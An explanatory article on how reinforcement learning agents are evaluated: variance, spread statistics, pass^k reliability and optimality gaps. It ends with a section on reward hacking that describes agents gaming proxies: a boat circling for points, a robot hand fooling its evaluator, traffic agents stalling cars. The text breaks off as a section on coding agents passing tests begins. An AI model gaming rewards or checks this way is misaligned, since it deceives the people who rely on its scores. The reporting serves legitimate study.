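# Evaluating reinforcement learning agents: reward, convergence, stability, generalisation and their limits

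## What an evaluation of a reinforcement learning agent has to answer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program receives numbers called rewards as it acts, and over many attempts a learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of them. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and large language models.

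Evaluating a reinforcement learning agent means finding out how well it does its task, how reliably, and under which conditions. Evaluators usually run the trained agent many times and report the average reward it collects. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, say that about 200 runs is typical. Measuring performance is also the main kind of experiment in the field. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found such experiments in 91% of the empirical reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference. An average is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves out a lot, and what it leaves out depends on what the evaluator averaged over.

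### A warehouse robot

The following example and its numbers are fictional. A wheeled robot carries parcels from a loading dock to packing stations in a warehouse. The agent is the part that learns and decides, here the robot's control program. The environment is everything the agent interacts with, including shelves, the floor, people and other robots. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, even the robot's own motors and sensors. Wheel wear is therefore a change in the environment, and a test with new wheels may not predict how the same program drives a year later.

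The state is the full situation at one moment, including where the robot, the parcel and every person are, how fast each is moving, and how slippery the floor is. The agent receives only partial information about the state, called an observation, such as the readings of a laser scanner and a battery gauge. One observation can fit many states, as Murphy (2024) illustrates in *Reinforcement Learning* with an image of a door that could come from many places in a building. Once per second the agent chooses an action, such as a speed and a steering angle. It chooses using a rule called its policy, written π, which is usually a neural network.

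The robot earns 100 for a delivery and loses 1 for every second and 50 for every collision. An episode is one attempt at the task, and it ends when the robot delivers the parcel or after 120 seconds.

*Gymnasium* (Towers and colleagues, 2024), which describes a standard software interface for environments, distinguishes termination, when the task reaches an end state, from truncation, when a time limit cuts the episode off. If a worker comes to fetch the parcel after 120 seconds, the limit is part of the task. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the agent's input should then include the time remaining, since a detour that makes sense with 100 seconds left may be hopeless with five. If the limit only keeps training attempts short, the agent should learn to act as though it could keep driving past it.

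The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, with later rewards discounted or not:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … = Σ γᵗ·rₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, every reward counts in full, so a collision-free delivery after 40 seconds has a return of 100 − 40 = 60. One collision reduces this to 10, and a robot that never leaves the dock has a return of −120. With γ = 0.99, the return of the collision-free delivery falls to about 34. A collision in the first second still lowers the return by 50, but one in the fortieth second lowers it by only 34.

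Murphy gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the sum finite when the interaction could be endless, and it encourages the agent to reach its goals sooner. Neither reason implies that the warehouse owner should mind a late collision less than an early one. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, notes that researchers working with Atari games train agents on discounted rewards but report undiscounted ones, which is a different objective. Castro asks them to state both discount factors. From here on, all of the robot's scores are undiscounted (γ = 1).

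Chance enters every episode, so one return does not settle how good a policy is. The quantity that most evaluations aim at is the expected return:

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ·rₜ]

The E stands for the average over all episodes the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. Nobody can observe J(π) directly in a warehouse, so an evaluator estimates it by running a number of episodes, called rollouts, with the policy held fixed and averaging their returns.

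### Where the variation comes from

If the robot runs the same errand twice with the same policy, the returns will differ, because people step into the aisle, wheels slip, and some policies choose their actions partly at random. Flageat and colleagues give the example of a breakfast robot with two possible policies that have the same expected return. One policy cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns all the eggs the remaining 15%, while the other cooks a slightly plainer breakfast every day.

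The same can happen in the warehouse. Policy A delivers in 30 seconds. On nine trips out of ten it has no collisions and its return is 70, but on the tenth it collides twice and its return is −30. Policy B takes 40 seconds and never collides, so its return is always 60. Both policies have an expected return of 60, but at 200 deliveries a day, policy A causes about 40 collisions and policy B causes none.

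Training also causes variation. A training run is one complete execution of the learning algorithm, and it produces one policy. Repeating the run with a different seed, the number that starts the random number generators, produces a different policy. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trace this variation to the neural network's random initial weights and to the stream of experience each agent receives. They also trained 1,000 agents with one algorithm, DQN, on Mountain Car, a toy problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The mean final return was about −425, but this was not typical of the agents, because most ended near −450 and a smaller group near −250.

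*Why2Speak* (2026) trained agents on two rewards with three seeds each, and the results varied more between seeds than between rewards. For one reward, a measured effect on the agent's behaviour was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 across the three seeds, so a single training run could have given either sign. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity and found that 38 did not discuss repeated training runs.

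An agent's performance also depends on its environment. A policy that does well in one warehouse may do badly in another with narrower aisles, or in the same one after the floor is waxed. The choice of test environments can even change which algorithm looks better. Castro compared DQN with a later algorithm, Rainbow, on several selections of Atari games, and their ranking changed with the selection.

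A single average hides how much results vary across whatever the evaluator averaged over, and it gives no information about the effect of whatever the evaluator held fixed. The mean of 200 rollouts of one policy in one warehouse hides how much the trips differ, and it cannot be used to tell what another training run or another building would yield. A mean taken over rollouts, training runs and warehouses together hides all three kinds of variation.

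Nor can extra rollouts make up for missing training runs. Bjorck and colleagues (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, worked out the arithmetic for an average over R training runs with S rollouts each. Its variance (a measure of spread, the square of the standard deviation explained below) is

(variance between runs) / R + (variance between rollouts) / (R × S)

Raising S shrinks only the right-hand term, and how much that helps depends on the task. For a simulated walking robot, the variance between runs was about 80,000 and the variance between rollouts about 1,900, so nearly all the uncertainty came from training. For a simulated reaching arm, the figures were about 35,000 and 176,000. Even for the arm, with ten training runs, going from 10 to 100 rollouts per run would have reduced the standard deviation of the average by a factor of only 1.2.

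### Judging a policy and judging an algorithm

Suppose five training runs of the robot's algorithm produce policies with expected returns of 65, 60, 60, 55 and −120. In the failed run, the agent learned to sit at the dock, where it cannot hit anything.

The warehouse operator will install one of the five policies and can discard the rest, so the failed run wasted only computing time. The operator needs to know how long deliveries take under the chosen policy in this building, how often the robot collides, and how bad the worst trips are. If the operator estimated all five returns from rollouts and picked the highest, luck probably raised the winner's score slightly, so the final figure should come from a new set of rollouts. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, likewise separates validation, which is used to choose among designs, from the final evaluation of a frozen method.

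A researcher who designed the algorithm wants to know what will happen when other people run it. For that purpose, each policy is one random sample of what the algorithm can produce, and the numbers that matter are the mean over runs, 24, and the failure rate, one run in five. The 65 is of little use. Jordan and colleagues formally measure an algorithm by J(π_final), where π_final is the policy that a training run returns. Because the run involves chance, J(π_final) is a random variable. Researchers also have to choose which policy counts as the one returned. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) note in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers commonly take either the last policy of the run or the best of those they tested along the way.

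*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) uses the same division, measuring variation across training runs separately from variation across rollouts of a fixed policy. Which measures someone needs depends more on the decision they face than on their job title. An operator who retrains the robot every month because the shelves keep moving reruns the algorithm each time, and so also needs the researcher's measures of variation across training runs.

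### Five statistics in plain words

The mean is the sum of the results divided by their number. A percentile is a cut-off value, such as the 5th percentile, which 5% of results lie at or below. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a single result from the mean. The standard error is the typical distance of the estimated mean from the true mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of results. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimated mean, often about two standard errors either way. If evaluators repeated the whole test many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean.

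For policy A, a sample in which exactly one trip in ten goes wrong gives these values:

| Statistic | 100 rollouts | 10,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 60 | 60 |
| 5th percentile | −30 | −30 |
| Standard deviation | 30 | 30 |
| Standard error | 3 | 0.3 |
| 95% confidence interval | 54 to 66 | 59.4 to 60.6 |

Extra rollouts give a more precise estimate of the mean, but they don't make the people in the aisle any safer, since policy A still collides on every tenth trip. For this reason, Chan and colleagues reject confidence intervals as a measure of spread. Researchers outside machine learning have also long confused the precision of a mean with the spread of the data. In *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, Habibzadeh (2025) gives the example of a blood sugar study of 36 people with a standard deviation of 30, and therefore a standard error of 5, and notes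 that many authors report the smaller number to make their data look less variable.

Small samples can make all five statistics misleading. Ten rollouts of policy A have a 35% chance of containing no collision, in which case the evaluator would record a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of zero. Patterson and colleagues encountered this problem with DQN on another toy problem, PuddleWorld, where about 5% of training runs ended very badly. A batch of ten runs has about a 60% chance of containing no bad runs. The batch in their example contained none, and several standard confidence intervals failed to contain the true mean.

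The textbook interval also assumes that results follow a bell curve around the mean. With the wider multiplier that statisticians use for small samples, the interval for the robot's five training runs is 24 ± 100, or −76 to 124. The upper end is impossible because the reward for a delivery is only 100.

### The questions in order

Whoever evaluates the warehouse robot, or any other agent, has these questions to answer:

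1. How much reward does the trained policy collect, and how should the evaluator set up the rollouts that measure it?
2. Does a high return mean that parcels arrive quickly and safely, or has the agent found some other way to earn it?
3. Has training stopped improving the policy, and which saved copy is the one to keep?
4. How far does performance swing within a training run, and from one run to the next?
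5. When one algorithm beats another over a handful of runs, is the difference real?
6. How does the policy do in buildings where it never trained?
7. Which rare failures can it produce, and how often do they occur?
8. If the scores come from a simulator, how well do they predict what the physical robot will do?
9. What can trials on the real floor, and records of earlier robots, add?
10. With all of this in hand, what may the evaluator claim, and what is still unknown?

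## Scoring a trained policy by the reward it collects

To turn a batch of rollouts into a score that other people can interpret, an evaluator has to:

1. freeze the policy, so that it stops learning;
2. decide whether it should keep choosing some actions at random, as it did in training;
3. fix the start states, the time limit and the discount factor;
4. run the rollouts;
5. report how the returns are distributed, as well as their mean.

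### Setting up the rollouts

Freezing a policy means stopping the learning algorithm from changing the network's weights. The evaluator should also freeze any running averages used to rescale sensor readings, because these affect the policy's behaviour too. Researchers often skip this step when they publish scores. According to Castro, those working on Atari games usually report the average return of the episodes played throughout training. That average combines many successive versions of the policy, most of which nobody will use.

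During training, most agents choose some actions at random to discover what works. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for robot control, trains a network that outputs a probability distribution over actions, from which the agent draws one. At test time the evaluator can keep this sampling or switch it off, as Flageat and colleagues did when they compared SAC with algorithms that don't sample. To predict how an installed robot will behave, the evaluator should test whichever version the owner will install. Switching sampling off can make a robot perform worse. For example, a robot that cannot tell two corners apart may repeat the same wrong turn forever, while one that sometimes acts at random eventually gets out.

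Start states should cover the conditions of use, so the warehouse robot's tests should include errands to every packing station, with full and nearly empty batteries. Start states also have to vary. On the deterministic Atari console, the same actions always produce the same game, so 200 rollouts of a policy without randomness would be identical. Castro describes the usual remedy, which is to begin each episode with a random number of do-nothing actions, up to 30. Researchers later added "sticky actions", where the emulator repeats the previous action instead of the new one, by default with a probability of 25%.

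When evaluators compare several policies, each should face the same start states and the same random disturbances. Otherwise one policy may score higher because it was tested under easier conditions. Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) use the same start states and disturbances for every algorithm they test in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*.

The time limit matters most for bad policies. If it were cut from 120 to 60 seconds, the robot that never leaves the dock would have a return of −60 instead of −120.

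### Settings that change the score

Researchers rarely write the software around an environment themselves, and its default settings can affect the score as much as the policy does. Castro works through the options for Atari games, using DQN as the test algorithm:

- **Frame skip.** The emulator repeats each action for several video frames, now usually four, though the first studies used five. Changing this number alters how often the agent can react, and it had a large effect on DQN's scores.
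- **Action set.** The joystick and its button allow 18 different inputs, but most libraries offer the agent only those that do something in the game at hand. In *Phoenix* this leaves eight. The smaller set can make a game easier or harder than its designers intended.
- **Life loss.** Many games give the player several lives. An episode can end when the player loses one life or when the whole game is over. Two popular libraries, Gymnasium and Dopamine, wait for the end of the game by default, while CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end the episode at the first lost life. The choice had a large effect on DQN, so two researchers who both accept the defaults may report scores that aren't comparable.
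- **Reward clipping.** All of these libraries cut every reward to between −1 and 1 by default, to keep learning stable across games. The agent then sees no difference between an event worth 1 point and one worth 1,000. A score added up from clipped rewards counts events, and says little about points.

The same problems can arise in the warehouse. Suppose an engineer lets the robot choose an action four times per second instead of once, but leaves the penalty at 1 point per action. The total penalty for a 22-second trip then rises from 22 points to 88. A discount factor of 0.99 per action also becomes about 0.96 per second, so rewards and penalties near the end of the trip count for less. A score should therefore come with the library's name and version and a full list of settings.

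### Discounting can break a tie the wrong way

Suppose the engineers retrain the robot and get two new candidate policies, again called A and B. Policy A delivers in 20 seconds but collides once in 4% of its episodes. Policy B always delivers in 22 seconds and never collides. A's return is 80 on a trip without a collision and 30 on a trip with one, so its mean return is 0.96 × 80 + 0.04 × 30 = 78. B's return is always 100 − 22 = 78.

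Now suppose the evaluator applies a discount factor of 0.99 per second, and A's collisions happen 10 seconds into the trip:

Policy B: 100 × 0.99²² − (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99²¹) = 80.16 − 19.84 ≈ 60.3

Policy A, clean trip: 100 × 0.99²⁰ − (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99¹⁹) = 81.79 − 18.21 = 63.58

Policy A, average: 63.58 − 0.04 × 50 × 0.99¹⁰ = 63.58 − 1.81 ≈ 61.8

Discounting favours the policy that collides, mostly because that policy is faster. Finishing two seconds sooner is worth 2 points without discounting but about 3.3 with it, because the 100 points for the delivery also arrive sooner and lose less of their value. Discounting also reduces the average penalty for A's collisions from 2 points to 1.8.

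Evaluators should therefore normally leave rewards undiscounted when episodes are short. If a task has no natural end, they can measure reward per hour instead. Castro adds that algorithms may train with different discount factors, but anyone comparing them must score them all with the same one.

### Reporting the spread and the worst episodes

Without discounting, A and B have the same mean and differ only in the distribution of their returns. *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) shows that a mean can mislead even for a single trained agent. The study trained ten agents with each of three algorithms on five Atari games, then had every agent play 100 games. On *Q\*bert*, the scores from one algorithm, A2C, formed two clusters. The mean, 2,425, fell between them and was among the agents' least common scores. Its standard error was only 54, so reporting the mean plus or minus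 the error, as is usual, would have made the result look precise. Clary and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution. Playing extra games with a trained agent takes far less computation than training another one.

A histogram is the best report, but evaluators often need a number as well. The main candidates are:

- **Interquartile range (IQR):** the 75th percentile minus the 25th, or the width of the middle half of the results.
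- **Median absolute deviation (MAD):** the median distance of a result from the median. Flageat and colleagues prefer it because a few odd rollouts barely move it.
- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR):** the average of the worst results, for example the worst 5%.
- **Lower confidence bound (LCB):** the mean minus α times a measure of spread, where α states how much the user dislikes variation. Flageat and colleagues borrowed it from Bayesian optimisation, a method for searching with few trials. Despite its name, it is not the lower end of a confidence interval for the mean, and extra rollouts don't pull it towards the mean.

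For the two robot policies, they give:

| Summary of the returns | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 78 | 78 |
| Median | 80 | 78 |
| IQR | 0 | 0 |
| MAD | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 9.8 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 40 | 78 |
| LCB with standard deviation, α = 1 | 68.2 | 78 |
| LCB with MAD, any α | 78 | 78 |

The worst 5% of A's episodes are the 4% with a collision and another 1% without, so the CVaR is (4 × 30 + 1 × 80) / 5 = 40. The collisions don't affect the IQR or the MAD, because both are designed to exclude the influence of rare results. Flageat and colleagues suggest replacing the mean with the median when there are few rollouts, but here the median would put A ahead.

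The IQR suits questions about ordinary days, such as how much delivery times vary when a manager plans shifts at the packing stations. CVaR suits tasks where the worst episodes cause the most harm. Its value depends on the cut-off. For policy A, it is 30 for the worst 1% and 70 for the worst 20%. Estimating it also takes many rollouts. In 200 rollouts, the worst 5% is only ten episodes, so the CVaR would be 55 if five of them were collisions and 30 if all ten were.

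The LCB is useful for ranking policies by a single number that balances average performance against consistency. Flageat and colleagues tested it with 256 rollouts per policy on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. When only the starting position varied, policies trained with SAC had a mean return of 7,269, compared with 5,306 for an evolution strategy, an algorithm that improves a network by trying random changes to its weights. Ranking by the LCB with α = 2,000 reversed the order, with scores of 3,646 for SAC and 4,627 for the evolution strategy.

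That α looks extreme because the spread was tiny, with a MAD of 1.7 for SAC and 0.3 for the evolution strategy. To prefer the evolution strategy, a user would have to value a one-point reduction in spread more than 1,000 points of mean return. Flageat and colleagues point out that users can choose α after the runs, when all the statistics are available. Choosing it then is convenient but lets an evaluator pick the winner, so it is safer to choose α beforehand.

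### Success on repeated attempts

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions, such as looking up a booking or issuing a refund. The reward is often 1 for success and 0 for failure, in which case the mean return is the success rate. Users also want to know whether an agent that succeeds at a task once will succeed at it again.

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a measure for this called pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of them does. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

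pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight, but it succeeds on all eight only 43% of the time. Measuring whether at least one attempt succeeds makes sense for programming tasks with automatic tests, where the user can throw away failed attempts. An agent handling a customer's refund request gets one attempt, and a company with many such customers needs all of their requests to go well.

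Estimating pass^k takes some care. The obvious method is to raise the observed success rate to the power k, but Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this gives answers that are too high on average. For an agent with a true rate of 90%, tested ten times, it gives 55% on average for k = 8, when the correct value is 43%. The unbiased method asks what fraction of all possible groups of k attempts contain only successes. With c successes in n attempts, this is

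C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. It is right on average but jumps around when n is small: ten successes out of ten give 100%, and nine out of ten give 20%.

The calculation also has to be done separately for each task before the results are averaged. If an agent always succeeds at one task and succeeds 80% of the time at another, its average success rate is 90%. Its pass^8 is (100% + 17%) / 2, or about 58%, not the 43% that comes from raising the 90% average to the eighth power.

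Extra attempts at the same tasks cannot replace extra tasks, for the same reason that extra rollouts cannot replace extra training runs. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. When they used the average success rate to estimate the rate across the wider population of tasks, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks would have given 2.5 points.

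Several teams measured consistency in 2026. The largest of these tests, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), gave agents 507 office tasks in areas such as retail, hotel bookings and car insurance. Each agent talked to a simulated user and changed records in a database, which the test checked for missing or unwanted changes. Every agent tried every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and had a pass^20, the share of tasks solved on all 20 attempts, of 47.5%. Kimi-K3 was 9 points behind on single attempts, at 57.4%, but 30 points behind on pass^20, at 17.6%. The small open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was 11%.

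Li and colleagues used the method that overestimates pass^20. It counts a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts as 36% of a success, so the true figures are probably lower. Even so, they are far higher than they would be if all tasks were equally hard. An agent with a 66.5% chance of success on every task would succeed in all 20 attempts about 0.03% of the time. Claude Opus 5 must therefore succeed almost always on some tasks and rarely on others, which is better for a company than equal reliability on every task if it can find out which tasks are which.

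Other tests show similar gaps. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three attempts instead of at least one. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which used 17 tasks, Claude Opus 5 again had the best pass^3, at 78.8%.

The evidence on whether better models are closing the gap is mixed. *New Paper*, a 2026 newsletter post, reported that agents' reliability had improved only modestly over 18 months, while their accuracy had improved substantially. But *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), which tested agents on finding the causes of software failures, found that using a stronger model mostly improved consistency. The share of cases solved at least once in three attempts rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, while the share solved on some attempts but not others fell from 32–36% to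 7–8%.

Training with rewards can have the same effect. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on the office tasks. In the banking tasks, the single-attempt success rate rose from 48% to 62%. Across all the tasks, however, the two versions were almost equally likely to solve a task at least once in 20 attempts. Training seems mainly to have made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

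Many published scores don't show how consistently an agent performs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that researchers often report only the single-attempt success rate, and too often base it on one run. One run can be far off. With the weaker model in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, the same agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% on three passes through the same cases.

### How far a return is from the best possible

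Unlike a success rate, which cannot exceed 100%, a return of 78 has no fixed scale. Multiplying every reward by ten would turn it into 780 without changing the robot's behaviour, and the return alone does not show whether the best possible policy would reach 79 or 95.

The usual solution is to rescale the score between two reference values:

normalised score = (score − low reference) / (high reference − low reference)

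For Atari games, the low reference score comes from random play and the high one from a human player. Researchers can then average over games whose scores differ by orders of magnitude. Castro points out that the human player was the test gamer employed for the original DQN study, so "superhuman" in this literature means better than that player.

The choice of references can make a policy look better than it is. Suppose the high reference is a human driver, who averages 85 with the warehouse robot. If the low reference is a robot that never leaves the dock, which scores −120, a policy that averages 78 gets a normalised score of 97%. If the low reference is the program the warehouse already uses, which averages 70, the same policy gets 53%. The second figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to replace that program.

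Neither reference is the best possible result, which is unknown for most tasks. Ibrahim and colleagues get around this by constructing the task from its solution. Their method, called converse optimality, starts from the Bellman equation, which every optimal solution satisfies:

V\*(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + γ·E[V\*(s′)] }

Here c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and V\*(s) is the lowest expected total cost from state s onwards. Normally the designer knows how the system moves and has to find V\*, which is intractable for most complicated systems. Ibrahim and colleagues choose V\* and the costs first and solve for the laws of motion that make the equation true. This also gives them the optimal policy. A program checks the equation numerically at a grid of states and simulates the optimal policy to make sure the system doesn't run out of control.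 The learning algorithm never sees the solution.

When V\* is known, evaluators can report the optimality gap, which is the policy's extra cost divided by the optimal cost, and regret, which is the extra cost added up step by step along the policy's own path. Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, also correct for time limits. When a test stops early, they add the known optimal cost of continuing from the last state, so that a perfect policy has a gap of zero.

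Ibrahim and colleagues tested five standard algorithms on simulated robot arms and vehicles. TD3 came closest to the optimum when the arms started from varied positions, and PPO did when they always started from the same one. PPO also came closest on the vehicles, although it had more training there than some of its rivals. An ordinary benchmark would give only these rankings. The gaps to the optimum show that even the best algorithms did badly, with average extra costs of about 58, 65 and 16 times the optimal cost, respectively. Ouerdane and colleagues describe PPO on the vehicles as "near the certified optimum", but it was near only in comparison with the others, whose gaps were in the thousands. The ratio of extra cost to optimal cost becomes very large when the optimal cost is close to zero, so it is best read alongside the regret.

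Knowing the optimum also lets researchers pool results from very different tasks. Ouerdane and colleagues describe an experiment with 160 generated control problems, 80 for each of two versions of PPO that differed only in the routine that updates the network's weights. The researchers divided each policy's cost by the optimal cost for its problem and found that the variance of these ratios was 2.6 times as large for one version as for the other.

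These benchmarks cover a narrow class of tasks. The first set assumes quadratic costs and bell-shaped random disturbances that don't depend on the state. Ouerdane and colleagues extend the method to other kinds of disturbance, to abrupt switches in the best action and to agents that see only part of the state. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that good results on their tasks do not guarantee good results elsewhere.

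Nobody has proved the best achievable average reward in a warehouse full of people, but an evaluator can still calculate the most a policy could fall short of it. If the shortest route takes 12 seconds at the robot's top speed, no policy can average more than 88, so a policy that averages 78 is at most 10 points below the best.

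## Checking that the reward measures the task

A policy can come close to the best possible return and still do its job badly, because the return measures only what the designer wrote into the reward. Designers usually write down something easier to measure than what they want. The warehouse owner wants parcels to reach the right packing stations undamaged, but the robot's software adds 100 points whenever a scanner at a station registers a parcel. Researchers call such a stand-in a proxy reward and the intended outcome the true objective. Earning a high proxy reward in a way that defeats the true objective is called reward hacking, specification gaming or reward gaming.

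### How a loop can pay better than the job

Suppose the engineers want the robot to practise several errands in a row. They let each episode run for the full 120 seconds instead of ending it at the first delivery, and they start some episodes at a packing station with a parcel already on board. The scanner doesn't check whether it has seen a parcel before. The robot can therefore drop a parcel, pick it up and drop it again every 4 seconds, which makes 30 "deliveries" per episode:

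30 × 100 − 120 = 2,880

A genuine 20-second delivery earned 80 under the old rules. Even under the new rules, a robot that starts at the dock and needs 20 seconds each way can deliver only three parcels, for a return of 180.

Further training widens the gap between the reward and the task. A robot that can barely drive earns points only by getting a parcel to a station, so at first a higher return also serves the owner. But the learning algorithm keeps trying variations and reinforces those that earn more. Once the robot has accidentally dropped the same parcel twice, repeating that earns far more than driving faster. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models. Early in training, a high proxy reward goes with real quality, but continued optimisation pushes a model towards unusual outputs, where the proxy is unreliable.

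OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored 20% more than human players on average.

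Rewards based on human judgement can also fail to measure the task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluator.

### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out which proxies are safe to optimise. Let J₁ be the expected return under the true reward and J₂ the expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, over a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

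J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The policy π has a higher proxy return than the other policy but a lower true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, for an owner who values all three equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

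That robot has only eight policies, but most agents can adjust the probabilities of their actions continuously. The main theorem is much stricter for these agents. It applies whenever the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that it includes every small variation on some policy. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

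The reason is that an expected return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy does so, with later visits discounted. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are these visit counts, and each reward defines the direction in which its return rises fastest. If the directions for the two rewards differ at all and the policy can vary freely, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other.

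Suppose the warehouse owner thinks the penalty for a collision should be 60 points, but the engineers set it to 50. A policy that is 11 seconds faster per trip and has one extra collision every five trips gains an average of 11 − 10 = 1 point per trip under the engineers' reward. Under the owner's reward, it loses 12 − 11 = 1 point. The robot's reward is therefore hackable, though the harm here is tiny.

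The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, that the agent can reach every state, and that rewards don't depend on earlier history. It still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. But for a finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, there is always an unhackable proxy whose ranking of them differs from the true one.

Skalse and colleagues stress that an agent won't necessarily game a hackable proxy, since training may never reach the policies that would exploit it. Their definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but well on the true reward, which are less worrying. Still, specifying a reward carefully can rarely prove it safe. They recommend validating a policy before deployment.

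### More capable agents and worse outcomes

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how often gaming happens. They wrote nine proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained agents on each proxy, scored them on a separate true reward, and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Agents with larger networks usually earned more proxy reward, but with five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. With four of those five, the true reward fell abruptly at a certain network size.

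In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a highway from a ramp. The true objective was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, but larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but the average commute got longer because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

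These results look better or worse depending on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true objective. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" objective was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk further but used more insulin, which many patients would call an improvement. With the other four proxies, more capable agents did not do worse on the true objective. One of these proxies rewarded a plane in *Riverraid* for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and agents that did this better also tended to get higher game scores.

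### Mistakes in the reward code

A reward can also be wrong because of a programming error. In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which agents assign electric cars to charging stations in simulated traffic in Rabat and Tangier. They found five defects that caused no crashes and left the results looking plausible.

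One defect caused the program to count and penalise a car that couldn't get a place at a charging station every second instead of only once. In one configuration, it recorded an average of 9,402 rejections per episode for 75 cars, or 125 times the number of cars. On average, the defect inflated the count by a factor of about 94 to 103 in Rabat and 9 to 13 in Tangier, depending on the agent.

Another defect almost erased the part of the reward that covers detours. The code rescaled the distance to between 0 and 1 for the neural networks and then divided it by 10,000, so at the end of a charging trip the detour term was at most a ten-thousandth of its intended size. A simpler agent that used a lookup table received distances in metres and kept the full term, so the benchmark compared agents with different objectives.

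The remaining three defects were a reward limit that stayed on when it should have been off, a random number generator that the agents shared with the environment, and four inputs that the documentation listed but the networks never received. Because of the shared generator, agents with the same seed faced different station failures. Moumni and colleagues ran 56 more training runs to check whether this had changed the conclusion of an earlier experiment, and detected no change.

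Testing for such errors takes little effort. An engineer can feed the reward function a known distance and check that each term has the expected size, or keep one car waiting for several seconds and check that the counter rises by exactly one. Running every agent's reward code on the same event shows whether the agents all have the same objective. Moumni and colleagues put these tests into an eight-item checklist, which later caught two more defects in the same project but missed three others. Their audit covers a single project, and they did not measure how much the reward errors changed the agents' performance.

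### Coding agents that pass tests without doing the task

Coding agents use language models to write and run software. Evaluators usually judge their success with automated tests, which are a proxy for working software.

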